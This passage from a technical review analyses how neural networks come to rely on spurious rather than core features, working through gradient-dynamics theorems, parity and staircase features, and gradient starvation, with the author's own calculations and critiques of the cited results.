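| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 70.0% | 97.1% |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 45.0% | 94.8% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | demographic group mentioned | 58.2% | 92.2% |

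These networks started from pre-trained weights rather than small random ones, and the researchers used validation data to choose when to stop training. The results therefore do not test the theorem, and the dynamics up to T₀ do not explain why the worst-group accuracies were well above zero.

### When the core feature is imperfect too

In Chen and colleagues' model, the two features have equal strength, and neither always matches the label. They differ only in how often they match it. Each input has one patch containing both features and one patch of noise.

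Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that both features match the label more often than not, and that the spurious feature matches it more often on average than the core feature. Under these assumptions, and given enough data, small initial weights and little noise, the network learns both features, and the spurious projection grows by more than the core projection at every step.

The theorem uses a linear activation, ψ(z) = z. Because the output weights are fixed, the network is then a linear model written with more parameters than it needs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The squared growth rule no longer applies, so the widening gap of the tensor power method also disappears.

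The example from the opening section shows how the proof works. In it, the core feature matches the label on 75% of training examples and the spurious feature on 85%. Let C and S be the sizes of the core and spurious features' contributions to the output. Ignoring noise, there are four kinds of example (own calculation).

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of examples | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
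| right | right | 63.75% | C + S |
| right | wrong | 11.25% | C − S |
| wrong | right | 21.25% | S − C |
| wrong | wrong | 3.75% | −C − S |

The proof tracks the sum S + C and the difference S − C separately. Only the two middle rows affect the difference. At the start, the 21.25% group raises it more than the 11.25% group lowers it, so it grows. As it grows, the loss weights shrink for the 21.25% group and rise for the 11.25% group, and the two effects balance at S − C = log(21.25/11.25) ≈ 0.64. With small enough steps, the difference approaches this value from below, so it keeps increasing and S grows by more than C at every step.

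By the same reasoning, S + C approaches log(63.75/3.75) ≈ 2.83. The contributions therefore end near C = 1.10 and S = 1.73, which are the log-odds of being right for features that are 75% and 85% accurate (own calculation). The network has learned a good deal of the core feature, but because S is larger than C, the predicted label always follows the spurious feature, and the core feature changes only how confident the prediction is.

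In Deng and colleagues' model, the path of training causes the network to rely on the spurious feature. Here, the cause is the loss, which is lower when the spurious feature gets more weight because that feature is the better predictor on the training data. The theorem would not apply if the core feature were a perfect predictor.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two versions of Colored MNIST. In the first, colour predicted the training labels better than the digit's shape did, and a network trained the ordinary way scored 17.1% on test data with a different relation between colour and label. Guessing would score about 50% on this two-class task, so the network was evidently relying on colour. In the second, shape was the better predictor, and the network scored 73.1%. Models trained without the colour problem scored 72.0% and 86.6% respectively, so colour seems to have lowered accuracy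 by about 13 points even in the second version.

They also froze the features learned by ordinary training in the first version and trained only the classifier on top, using objectives designed to resist spurious correlations. The best of these reached 67.7% on the same test. The frozen features therefore contained much of the information about shape, but the ordinary classifier had used little of it.

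Chen and colleagues offer Theorem 4.1 as an explanation for why retraining a classifier on such features works so well, but this does not quite follow in the linear network. The updates to the core and spurious projections are the same for every filter, except for a sign set by the filter's output weight. Every filter therefore learns the same mixture of the two features, and a new last layer can only rescale that mixture, unless it exploits small differences left over from the random initialization (own deduction). The theory could explain the retraining results only if different filters learned different mixtures.

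In an appendix, Chen and colleagues sketch a proof for nonlinear activations. It relies on Hu and colleagues' result that a two-layer network behaves like a linear model early in training, and it replaces the logistic loss with the squared loss. Chen and colleagues explain how to rescale their data to meet that result's conditions. They note that applying the same filters to both patches might change the dynamics slightly, and suggest a further result to close this gap. They omit the rest of the derivation, saying it would be similar. Even a complete proof would cover only the early, nearly linear part of training, so it could not show whether the better-correlated feature keeps its lead once the network becomes strongly nonlinear.

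### Comparing the strength thresholds

For a perfect core feature, the linearised analyses of Yang and colleagues and of Fazla and Hashemi both predict that the network learns the spurious feature first when (2q − 1)·β_s² > β_c², where β_s and β_c are the lengths of the spurious and core feature vectors. With the cubic activation, the exponent is 3 instead of 2. The table gives the strength ratio β_s/β_c above which the spurious feature is learned first under each condition, assuming both features start equal in the cubic case (own calculations).

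| Analysis | Threshold for β_s/β_c | q = 0.95 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised network | (2q − 1)^(−1/2) | 1.05 | 2.24 |
| Cubic activation | (2q − 1)^(−1/3) | 1.04 | 1.71 |

At q = 0.95, the linearised analysis and the cubic network give practically the same result, but at q = 0.6 they can differ on which feature leads. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, its relative growth is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the linearised analysis, so the core feature leads, whereas in the cubic network it is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the spurious feature leads.

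The extra power of the feature strength β_s comes from the starting weights. A filter's response to the spurious patch has size z = β_s·s_j. Substituting this into the growth rule gives a coefficient proportional to (2q − 1)·β_s², with the same β_s² as in the linear case. But the response also starts at β_s times the initial projection, so a stronger feature has a head start. In the linearised analysis, the network's output starts at zero and no feature has a head start (own derivation).

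The analyses differ more in the size of the spurious feature's lead than in the threshold. With β_s = 2β_c and q = 0.95, the spurious contribution in the linearised network is 3.6 times the core contribution throughout the first steps. In the cubic network, if both of a filter's projections start at 0.01, its spurious contribution is about five million times its core contribution when its spurious projection reaches 1 (own calculation). By Fazla and Hashemi's approximate calculation, the growth of the majority's margin slows from the start in the kernel regime, whereas in the cubic network it speeds up until the loss weights shrink.

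Neither case closely matches an ordinary ReLU network in which both layers are trained. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the spurious feature in such a network grows exponentially, which is faster than in the linear phase but without the finite-time blow-up of the cubic rule. The five-million-fold gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of activation.

Each condition implies that the spurious feature's advantage disappears at q = 0.5, where the two groups' effects cancel. Deng and colleagues use this in their training method, progressive data expansion, which starts training on a small balanced set.

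### After the spurious feature

Theorem 2.2 covers training up to T₀, when the spurious feature first becomes large enough to change the loss weights. After that, the majority's loss weights fall and the minority's rise. If the core contribution is still negligible, the spurious projection stops growing when the two groups' gradients along it cancel, at a spurious contribution of log(q/ε), or about 2.94 at q = 0.95.

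The core feature still grows after that point, but more slowly. The average loss weight is then 2q(1 − q) = 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start, so for a given projection the core feature grows at 19% of its earlier rate. Qiu and colleagues find the same factor, 4q(1 − q), for the core gradient in their Boolean setting after the network has learned the spurious feature. In the example with β_s = 2β_c, this slowdown would increase the time the core projection takes to blow up from 7.2 to about 34 times that of the spurious projection, if nothing else interfered (own calculations). The theorem states that the core projection is of order σ₀ only at T₀, so it does not imply that the network never learns the core feature.

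A more basic limitation is that the model can represent a feature's complexity only through its strength. Deng and colleagues write that the background in Waterbirds is much easier to learn than the intricate features of the birds, and they treat this as a case of β_c < β_s. But in their model, both features are single directions, and the network detects them in the same way, so making the core patch stronger is enough to reverse the outcome. A bird's shape may be hard to learn because the network has to combine many parts of the image, and making the bird brighter would not remove that difficulty. Chen and colleagues suggest that different correlation strengths can simulate differences in difficulty, but they also list learning difficulty among the factors their theory leaves out.

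## Feature complexity: parity and staircase features

Qiu and colleagues separate a feature's complexity from its strength by using inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Every coordinate then has the same strength, and features differ only in how many coordinates they use and how they combine them.

### The Boolean dataset

The core feature f_c depends on c of the input's d coordinates, and the spurious feature f_s depends on s different ones. Both features output +1 or −1, and the label y always equals f_c. The remaining coordinates are random and irrelevant. With probability q, the generator samples a random input where the two features agree, and otherwise a random input where they disagree.

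Suppose d = 4 and each feature is the product of two coordinates. The features agree on 8 of the 16 possible inputs. At q = 0.9, each of those has probability 0.9/8 = 0.1125, and each of the other 8 has probability 0.1/8 = 0.0125 (own calculation).

Both functions should output +1 on exactly half of all inputs. Each set of coordinates, core and spurious, is then uniformly random on its own, and the correlation appears only when the two sets are considered together.

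Compared with uniform sampling, this procedure multiplies the probability of each input by 1 + (2q − 1)·f_c·f_s. Multiplying that by the label, and using f_c² = 1, gives f_c + (2q − 1)·f_s. For any function g of the input, therefore,

average of y·g on the biased data = average of f_c·g + (2q − 1) · average of f_s·g,

where both averages on the right are over uniform inputs. Qiu and colleagues prove this when g is a product of coordinates, and every function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of such products, called its Fourier expansion. So as long as all loss weights are equal, the gradient is the same as if the inputs were uniform and the label were f_c + (2q − 1)·f_s.

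### Parities and staircases

A parity of degree k is the product of k coordinates, x₁x₂…x_k. It is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd, so flipping any one coordinate changes the output. The degree-2 parity is XOR with the sign reversed.

A staircase function of degree k is the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_k, where each term has one more coordinate than the last. To get a ±1 feature, Qiu and colleagues use the threshold staircase sc_k, which is +1 when the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Four of the eight inputs for k = 3 illustrate this definition.

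| Input | x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | Sum | sc₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The threshold staircase is a majority vote among its terms, which on uniform inputs are independent and equally likely to take either value. The first coordinate alone predicts sc₃ correctly on 75% of inputs (own calculation). For a parity of degree two or more, no single coordinate predicts the value correctly on more than 50% of inputs.

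When k is even, the vote can tie, and a tie counts as +1. The degree-14 staircase that Qiu and colleagues use as a core feature is therefore +1 on about 60% of inputs (own calculation), so it does not quite meet their requirement that features be balanced.

### Why gradient training finds parities hard and staircases easier

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains why parities are hard to learn. On uniform inputs, the products of any two different sets of coordinates have zero correlation. If the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄, the guess x₁x₂x₃x₅ is right half the time, the same as a guess with no correct coordinates. A learner that only measures correlations therefore can't tell when a guess is nearly right, and has to search through the possible sets. For a parity of degree 10 on 20 coordinates, there are 184,756 possible sets.

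Lower bounds show that learners that use only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need d^Ω(k) computational steps to learn the parity, meaning that the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. The difficulty is computational, since about k·log d examples contain enough information to identify the parity. If the labels have no noise, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly.

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn small parities, with d up to 30 and k up to 4, in a number of steps not far above this limit. In most of their networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. The weights on the relevant coordinates grew gradually during the plateau, but this growth was not visible in the loss or accuracy.

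With a staircase function, unlike a parity, learning only some of the coordinates can already improve prediction. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, consider functions whose products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but not x₁x₂x₃ alone. They prove that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d, in a regime where the hidden weights move. Any linear method needs on the order of d³ examples for either function. The small example above keeps the property after thresholding, since sc₃ = ½(x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃) (own calculation).

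In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) later introduced a finer measure, the leap, which is the largest number of new coordinates that the network has to find at once. They conjecture that online SGD, which uses fresh examples at every step, needs about d^(leap − 1) steps or about d steps, whichever is larger. The degree-4 staircase has leap 1 and the degree-4 parity has leap 4, so at d = 100 they would need about 100 steps and a million steps respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, with extra assumptions about how SGD runs.

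The staircase function is easier to learn than the degree-4 parity because learning each term helps the network learn the next. At the start, the gradient has a sizeable correlation with x₁, so the network learns x₁ first. Once the network depends on x₁, the term x₁x₂ contains only one unknown coordinate, and the network can find x₂ about as easily as it found x₁. For the parity, however, the initial signal on each relevant coordinate is only of order d^(−3/2), and the network has to align with all four coordinates together.

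### The gradient at initialization

In the linear phase, the gradient toward any parity of degree two or more is zero, except that a ReLU neuron receives a small gradient because it is active on only some inputs.

Following Barak and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues start every hidden weight at +1 or −1, with neurons in cancelling pairs as in Hu and colleagues' network. Take d odd, s and c even, and a neuron whose hidden weights are all +1 and whose output weight is +1. Its bias is too small to matter, so it is active exactly when most of the coordinates are +1. Its on-off state is (1 + Maj(x))/2, where Maj is the majority function, +1 or −1 according to which sign is more common. With the doubled logistic loss, the push on the neuron's weight for coordinate j is

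average of y · x_j · (1 + Maj(x))/2.

Suppose first that there is no spurious correlation. If j is a core coordinate, multiplying the label by x_j cancels that coordinate and leaves a product of c − 1 coordinates. If it is not, the result is a product of c + 1. Let ξ_k be the average of Maj(x)·x₁x₂…x_k, which is the majority function's Fourier coefficient for a set of k coordinates. The push is then ½ξ_{c−1} on a core coordinate and ½ξ_{c+1} on any other. The spurious feature adds terms of the same kind, multiplied by 2q − 1:

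| Coordinate | Push |
|---|---|
| Core | ½ξ_{c−1} + (q − ½)ξ_{s+1} |
| Spurious | ½ξ_{c+1} + (q − ½)ξ_{s−1} |
| Irrelevant | ½ξ_{c+1} + (q − ½)ξ_{s+1} |

For a neuron to pick out a feature, the weights on that feature's coordinates have to change more than the weights on irrelevant ones. Subtracting the last row from the other two gives

spurious gap = (q − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})

core gap = ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}).

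Barak and colleagues call such a difference a Fourier gap. Its sign depends on the neuron, so the comparison is between magnitudes.

The majority coefficients have an exact formula. They are zero for even k, and for odd k they alternate in sign, with magnitude

|ξ_k| = ξ₁ · C((d−1)/2, (k−1)/2) / C(d−1, k−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For d = 101, ξ₁ ≈ 0.0796, ξ₃ ≈ −0.000804 and ξ₅ ≈ 0.0000249. With a spurious parity of degree 2 and a core parity of degree 4, the two differences in brackets have magnitudes 0.0804 and 0.000829, a ratio of exactly 97. The spurious gap is larger when (q − ½) × 97 > ½, or

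q > ½ + 1/(2 × 97) ≈ 0.505 (own calculation).

So even a spurious feature that matches the label on 51% of examples has a larger gap than the core feature at the start. At q = 0.9, the spurious gap is about 78 times the core gap. The number of examples needed to detect a gap scales as the inverse square of the gap, so a learner would need about 6,000 times as many examples to detect the core gap as to detect the spurious one (own calculation).

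Qiu and colleagues give the size of ξ_k as roughly d^(−(k−1)/2). This appears to be too large by a factor of d^(1/2), because the exact formula gives d^(−k/2) for fixed k. Their exponent is correct for the ratio ξ_k/ξ₁, which *Searching for Regularity in Bounded Functions* (2022) bounds by (k/d)^((k−1)/2). The error cancels when comparing two features, but powers of d alone can be inaccurate when the degree is not small compared with d. For degrees 4 and 10, with d = 21 and q near 1, the core gap would be about 9,000 times smaller based on powers of d alone, but about 20 times smaller based on the exact coefficients (own calculation).

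Write Γ_k for the magnitude of ξ_{k−1} − ξ_{k+1}. The spurious gap is larger when

(2q − 1)·Γ_s > Γ_c,

which has the same form as the conditions on feature strength, with Γ in place of squared or cubed strength. Barak and colleagues' formulas imply that raising the degree from k to k + 2 multiplies Γ by (k − 1)/(d − k − 2). The next table gives the resulting thresholds for a core parity of degree 10 (own calculations).

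| Spurious degree | Threshold for q, d = 21 | Threshold for q, d = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.524 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.622 | 0.502 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.538 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

When the spurious and core features have the same degree, the spurious gap never exceeds the core gap, just as correlation alone did not put the spurious feature ahead in the earlier models. If the spurious feature is only slightly simpler, it has the larger gap at almost any correlation when inputs are long, but only at a strong correlation when they are short.

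### From one step to a trained network

These gaps describe a single gradient step. To show that the network then learns the spurious parity, Qiu and colleagues assume layer-wise training, which they again adapt from Barak and colleagues. The procedure updates the hidden layer with one large step on a big batch and sets the weights with below-average gradients to zero. It then freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem that SGD can solve.

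After the first step, suitable neurons have nearly equal weights on the spurious coordinates and none elsewhere, so they depend only on the sum of those coordinates. That is enough to compute a parity. For s = 2, the sum z = x₁ + x₂ is 2, 0 or −2, and

σ(z + 3) − 4σ(z + 1) + 8σ(z − 1)

equals 1, −1 and 1 in the three cases, which is x₁x₂ (own calculation). Qiu and colleagues bound the length of the vector of output weights by √s, but here it is already 9. The weights grow only in proportion to s, though, so the mistake affects the required number of steps and not the conclusion.

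The theorem states the required number of examples as d^O(s)/q. This dependence on q cannot be right, because the count stays finite at q = 0.5, where the spurious gap is zero and there is nothing to learn. The size of the gap would instead imply a count proportional to 1/(2q − 1)² (own deduction). The theorem also requires somewhat more than 2^s hidden units, or over 1,000 for degree 10, because a neuron's random starting signs have to suit the feature.

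The slow-down factor 4q(1 − q) for later training also rests on an idealisation. Qiu and colleagues assume that one part of the network has fitted the spurious feature as well as possible while the rest still outputs about zero. They do not prove that training both layers together leads to this state, and they leave analysing the whole course of training to future work.

### How complexity and correlation affect learning time

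The experiments train both layers together from standard random weights. The network has 100 hidden units and trains by online SGD in batches of 64, with 10,000 fresh examples per epoch. In the parity task, the input always has 20 coordinates, so changing the degree of the spurious feature doesn't change how hard the core feature is to learn on its own.

Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the correlation between the predicted label and the core feature on balanced data (the core correlation) reached 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. They repeated each setting 30 times and used q = 0.5 as the baseline.

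Plotted against the degree of the spurious feature, the time the network took to learn the core feature formed an arch, described in the paper as a concave U shape. The network learned the core feature fastest when there was no spurious correlation. Simple spurious features delayed learning most. The delay shrank as the spurious feature became more complex, but some delay remained even when it was almost as complex as the core feature.

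The thresholds above suggest why. With d = 21, the closest odd number to the 20 coordinates in the experiments, a degree-8 spurious parity has a larger initial gap than a degree-10 core parity when q exceeds 0.818. This includes q = 0.9, which Qiu and colleagues use in many of their experiments. The comparison is rough because their networks did not start from ±1 weights.

A hard spurious feature also lowers the core correlation when data are limited. With a degree-14 core staircase, a degree-10 spurious staircase and 60,000 training examples, the final core correlation was 0.76 without the spurious correlation and 0.56 at q = 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found the same effect in images that combine two pictures, one for each feature. When the network had to tell cats from dogs and the spurious picture showed a truck or a car, the core correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.375 at q = 0.95.

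Learning time depended little on the strength of the correlation up to about q = 0.8, then rose steeply. But even at q = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly in the online setting.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for this threshold. The first is that the spurious gradient exceeds the core gradient only when q is large enough. This explanation does not fit well for degrees 4 and 10, which they use in most of their parity plots, because the spurious gap is already larger at q = 0.524. The second is that what spurious neurons have learned is harder for gradient descent to undo when q is high. The slow-down factor 4q(1 − q) could also produce such a curve without any real threshold, since it falls from 0.64 at q = 0.8 to 0.04 at q = 0.99.

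The parity results varied widely between runs when the spurious degree and q were both high. With only 20,000 training examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the starting weights. The staircase results were much more consistent.

### Separate stages for parities, overlapping ones for staircases

With parities of degree 4 and 10 and q = 0.9, the network learned in two distinct stages. It first came to agree completely with the spurious feature, while its correlation with the core feature was still near zero. It learned the core feature later. This is expected from the gradient gaps, since for d = 21 the spurious gap is about 16 times the core gap (own calculation). A partly identified parity is also of no use for prediction, so the core feature has no visible effect until the network has found nearly all of its coordinates.

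Qiu and colleagues found no such separation with threshold staircases of degree 7 and 14, also at q = 0.9. The network fitted the low-degree terms of both functions before the higher-degree ones, so it learned the core and spurious features at the same time.

The network starts learning both staircases together because their first coordinates have similar correlations with the label. In the degree-7 spurious staircase, the first coordinate has a correlation of 0.3125 with the feature, which gives 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25 with the label at q = 0.9. In the degree-14 core staircase, the first coordinate's correlation with the label is 0.21. The spurious signal is only about 1.2 times as large as the core signal, and it would be smaller than the core signal if q were below about 0.84 (own calculations).

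The degree of a function does not by itself determine how hard it is to learn. A network can learn part of a degree-14 staircase from the first step, but almost nothing of a degree-10 parity. The spurious staircase is still easier here because it has half as many terms and each has more influence on the vote.

Qiu and colleagues consider staircase features the better model of real data because they produce loss curves more like those of real datasets. Many common benchmarks instead behave like the parity case, with an early spike in reliance on a very simple spurious feature. A method that uses an early network to identify minority examples can therefore succeed on those benchmarks and fail when the stages overlap.

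### Data size and training budget

Qiu and colleagues' main experiments never reuse an example, so more training always means more data. In a study of parity features, *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) separates the amount of training from the amount of data. It compares a three-layer fully connected network (MLP) with a small transformer. Each feature is a string of bits whose value is the parity of a hidden half of them, so an 18-bit feature is a parity of degree 9 among 18 coordinates. Paren controls how often each feature matches the label. For a spurious feature, this frequency is q.

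With one perfect feature and 10,000 training steps, the MLP improved steadily with more data. It reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but larger datasets made it worse. When every example was new, it failed on features of 12 bits or more.

The transformer fails on the 18-bit feature in two different ways. In the scaled setting, the number of training steps grows with the dataset, so the network sees each example about 320 times.

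| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training accuracy | 10,000 steps: test accuracy | Scaled steps: training accuracy | Scaled steps: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training set without learning the parity. It did not fit the training set of 80,000 examples in the same number of steps, but solved the problem completely with ten times as many. The two settings are identical at 8,000 examples, so the differences in that row show how much results vary between sets of runs.

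Longer training did not fully offset the difficulty of fitting more varied data. On a 22-bit feature, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. A network may therefore fail to learn a complex core feature in a fixed time because optimisation is slow, even when data are plentiful.

In one of Paren's experiments with competing features, an 8-bit feature matched the label 85% of the time, and a second feature of 6 to 12 bits matched it between 50% and 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better predictor in every case, even when it was the more complex one, though the transformer was trained for more steps on larger datasets. This result agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that an imperfect spurious feature delays learning of the core feature but doesn't prevent it.

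A harder test combined one perfect feature with five simple ones that each matched the label 60% of the time. A majority vote among the five would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent (own calculation). After 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set almost perfectly but had trouble using the perfect feature when it had 10 bits or more. With fresh examples at every step, the MLP improved, while the transformer often did worse.

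When the five weak features had only 2 bits each, both networks could handle a perfect feature of up to 12 bits. In Paren's data, shorter features also leave fewer random bits in the input, because constant padding fills the remaining places. That probably makes memorisation harder, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of complexity and need not contradict the finding that simpler spurious features do more harm (own deduction). Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem in their parity experiments by keeping the number of random coordinates fixed.

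The comparison between architectures is also limited because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP at the same width setting, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout. Paren trained both networks with variants of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, because plain SGD is sensitive to the learning rate and performs poorly on parities. The learning times therefore do not carry over directly to the SGD analyses.

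## Whether core learning can overtake an early spurious lead

A network that has learned only the spurious feature gets the minority examples wrong. Unless it memorises these examples, it can classify them correctly only by learning the core feature. Whether the core feature overtakes the spurious one depends on how much gradient the core feature still receives once the spurious feature has stopped growing, and on how long training continues.

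### Where the spurious feature stops growing

Suppose the network's output depends only on the spurious feature, and equals γ when that feature is +1 and −γ when it is −1. Majority examples then have margin γ and minority examples have margin −γ, so the average loss is

q·log(1 + e^(−γ)) + ε·log(1 + e^γ).

Raising γ lowers the first term and raises the second. The two effects balance when q·g(γ) = ε·g(−γ), where g is the loss weight. Writing out g gives q/(1 + e^γ) = ε·e^γ/(1 + e^γ), so e^γ = q/ε and

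γ* = log(q/ε) = log(q/(1 − q)).

Qiu and colleagues prove that no other function of the spurious coordinates has a lower logistic loss. At this margin, the network gives probability q to the label that the spurious feature indicates, which is how often that label is correct. For q = 0.9, γ* is 2.20. If q is 1, the margin has no balance point and keeps growing.

### How much gradient the core feature still receives

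At γ*, the loss weight is g(γ*) = ε for each majority example and g(−γ*) = q for each minority example. With 100 examples and q = 0.9, the 90 majority examples have a total loss weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the 10 minority examples have 10 × 0.9 = 9. The sum is 18, compared with 50 at the start of training, so 36% remains. In general, the average loss weight falls from ½ to qε + εq = 2qε, which is a factor of

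4qε = 4q(1 − q).

The two groups now have equal total weight, so the weighted data are equivalent to a balanced dataset. For neurons that have not learned the spurious feature, the gradient therefore points in the same direction as it would without the spurious correlation, but it is smaller, so core learning is slower. Qiu and colleagues prove this for their idealised two-part network.

The last column of the table shows the resulting learning times, calculated for this report under two assumptions. Without a spurious correlation, the network would need 100 units of time to learn the core feature. With one, it fits the spurious feature after 10 units, and the core gradient then immediately drops to its lower value.

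| q | γ* | Factor 4q(1 − q) | Time to learn the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 151 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 260 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 484 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 2,283 |

These times rise with q in the same way as the times Qiu and colleagues measured. The factor equals 1 − (2q − 1)², so a weak correlation, with 2q − 1 near zero, barely changes it.

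The same calculation explains why simpler spurious features do more harm. If the spurious feature were harder and the network fitted it after 80 units instead of 10, the total at q = 0.9 would be 136 instead of 260. Qiu and colleagues also attribute the greater harm to the core gradient dropping to its lower value earlier when the spurious feature is simpler.

The factor applies while the core feature contributes almost nothing to the output. Qiu and colleagues find that the slow-down becomes less severe at larger core margins, with the spurious margin at its best value for each. For very large core margins, the factor tends to 2√(qε), the square root of its original value, or 0.6 at q = 0.9 and 0.2 at q = 0.99 (own calculation). The table may therefore overstate the delay somewhat.

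A higher learning rate would not fully make up for the smaller gradient, because the gradient is also noisier relative to its size. The average loss weight falls from ½ to 2qε, while the average squared loss weight falls only from ¼ to qε. Estimating the core gradient equally well therefore takes about 1/(4qε) times as many examples per batch, or 25 times as many at q = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues trained with batches of 64, and at q = 0.99 about 53% of such batches contain no minority example (own calculations).

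### Gradient starvation

The idea that learning one feature can reduce the gradient available for learning another predates these results. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones in the same class. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) later gave a theory of the effect, which they define as a network minimising the cross-entropy loss using only some of the relevant features and failing to discover other predictive ones.

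The simplest example in *Gradient Starvation* trains a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes, the network reaches negligible loss using only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a change of optimizer did not bring back the curved boundary.

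In the separable arrangement, the horizontal coordinate predicts the label correctly on every training example, so q = 1 and all the loss weights shrink towards zero. If there are even a few counterexamples, the loss weights can't all vanish unless the network learns something besides this coordinate. The factor 4q(1 − q) measures how much gradient remains, and the minority examples supply half of that gradient, however few they are.

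### A crossing time for constant ε

The factor gives the size of the gradient, but not how long the core feature needs to catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate this with a reduced model of a single neuron, for their setting with an XOR core feature and a one-coordinate spurious feature. The neuron has a core weight w_c, a spurious weight w_s and an output weight a, all taken as positive. Its margins are

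majority: a(w_c + w_s)

minority: a(w_c − w_s).

The neuron starts classifying minority examples correctly when the core weight w_c exceeds the spurious weight w_s, because the minority margin then becomes positive.

Time is τ = ηt, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With G_maj and G_min again standing for the two groups' contributions to the average loss weight, the weights change at the rates

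dw_c/dτ = a²·(G_maj + G_min)·w_c

dw_s/dτ = a·(G_maj − G_min),

and the output weight always equals the spurious weight, a = w_s.

While w_c is negligible, the majority margin is w_s². The spurious weight therefore settles where w_s² = γ*, at √γ*. There, a² is γ* and G_maj + G_min is 2ε(1 − ε), so the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ε(1 − ε)γ*.

Starting from w₀, it reaches √γ* after

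τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/R.

This is Lemma 5.1 in the paper. The table (own calculations) uses w₀ = 0.001 and converts τ* into steps for a learning rate of 0.05, the rate used in the paper's smaller simulations.

| ε | γ* | R | τ* | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 | 11,400 |

The crossing time τ* depends only logarithmically on the starting weight w₀. At ε = 0.1, reducing w₀ a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.000001, raises τ* from 18 to 36. Reducing ε a hundredfold multiplies τ* by about 31.

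The lemma leaves out the core weight's effect on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this effect changes the crossing time by an amount that depends on ε but not on w₀, because the core weight is much smaller than the spurious one until shortly before the crossing. The lemma also starts with the spurious weight at √γ*. Reaching that point from a small starting weight w_s adds roughly log(√γ*/w_s)/(½ − ε) to the time. At ε = 0.1 and w_s = 0.01, this is about 12.5 units, for a total of about 31 (own calculation).

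They add that the core weight changes only by a constant factor during this climb. That constant depends on ε. In the reduced model, by the time the spurious weight is near its equilibrium, the core weight has grown by a factor of at least √(q/ε), which is about 3 at ε = 0.1 and 32 at ε = 0.001 (own calculation). For very small ε, the core feature would therefore need less time after the climb than the table gives.

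### Limits of the reduced model

The formula gives odd results when the spurious correlation is weak. R is largest at ε ≈ 0.18 and falls to zero as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.49, where the spurious feature is almost useless, τ* is 265, more than three times its value at ε = 0.01. This contradicts the results of Qiu and colleagues, whose networks learned the core feature fastest when there was no spurious correlation.

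The cause is the rule a = w_s, which sets the output weight equal to the spurious weight. As ε approaches 0.5, the equilibrium spurious weight goes to zero and so does the output weight, so the core weight has almost nothing to drive its growth. In an actual network, the output weight grows with the whole input weight vector, including its core part. A neuron with mostly core weights would grow at a rate proportional to 2ε(1 − ε), without the extra γ*, and this rate is highest at ε = 0.5 (own deduction). The formula is therefore informative only for fairly strong correlations. LaBonte and Muthukumar keep ε away from 0.5 in their analysis.

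The rule is doubtful even at strong correlations. The reduced model describes a core weight growing in a neuron that already has a large spurious weight, but in the simulations, the neurons with large core weights are the ones with small spurious weights.

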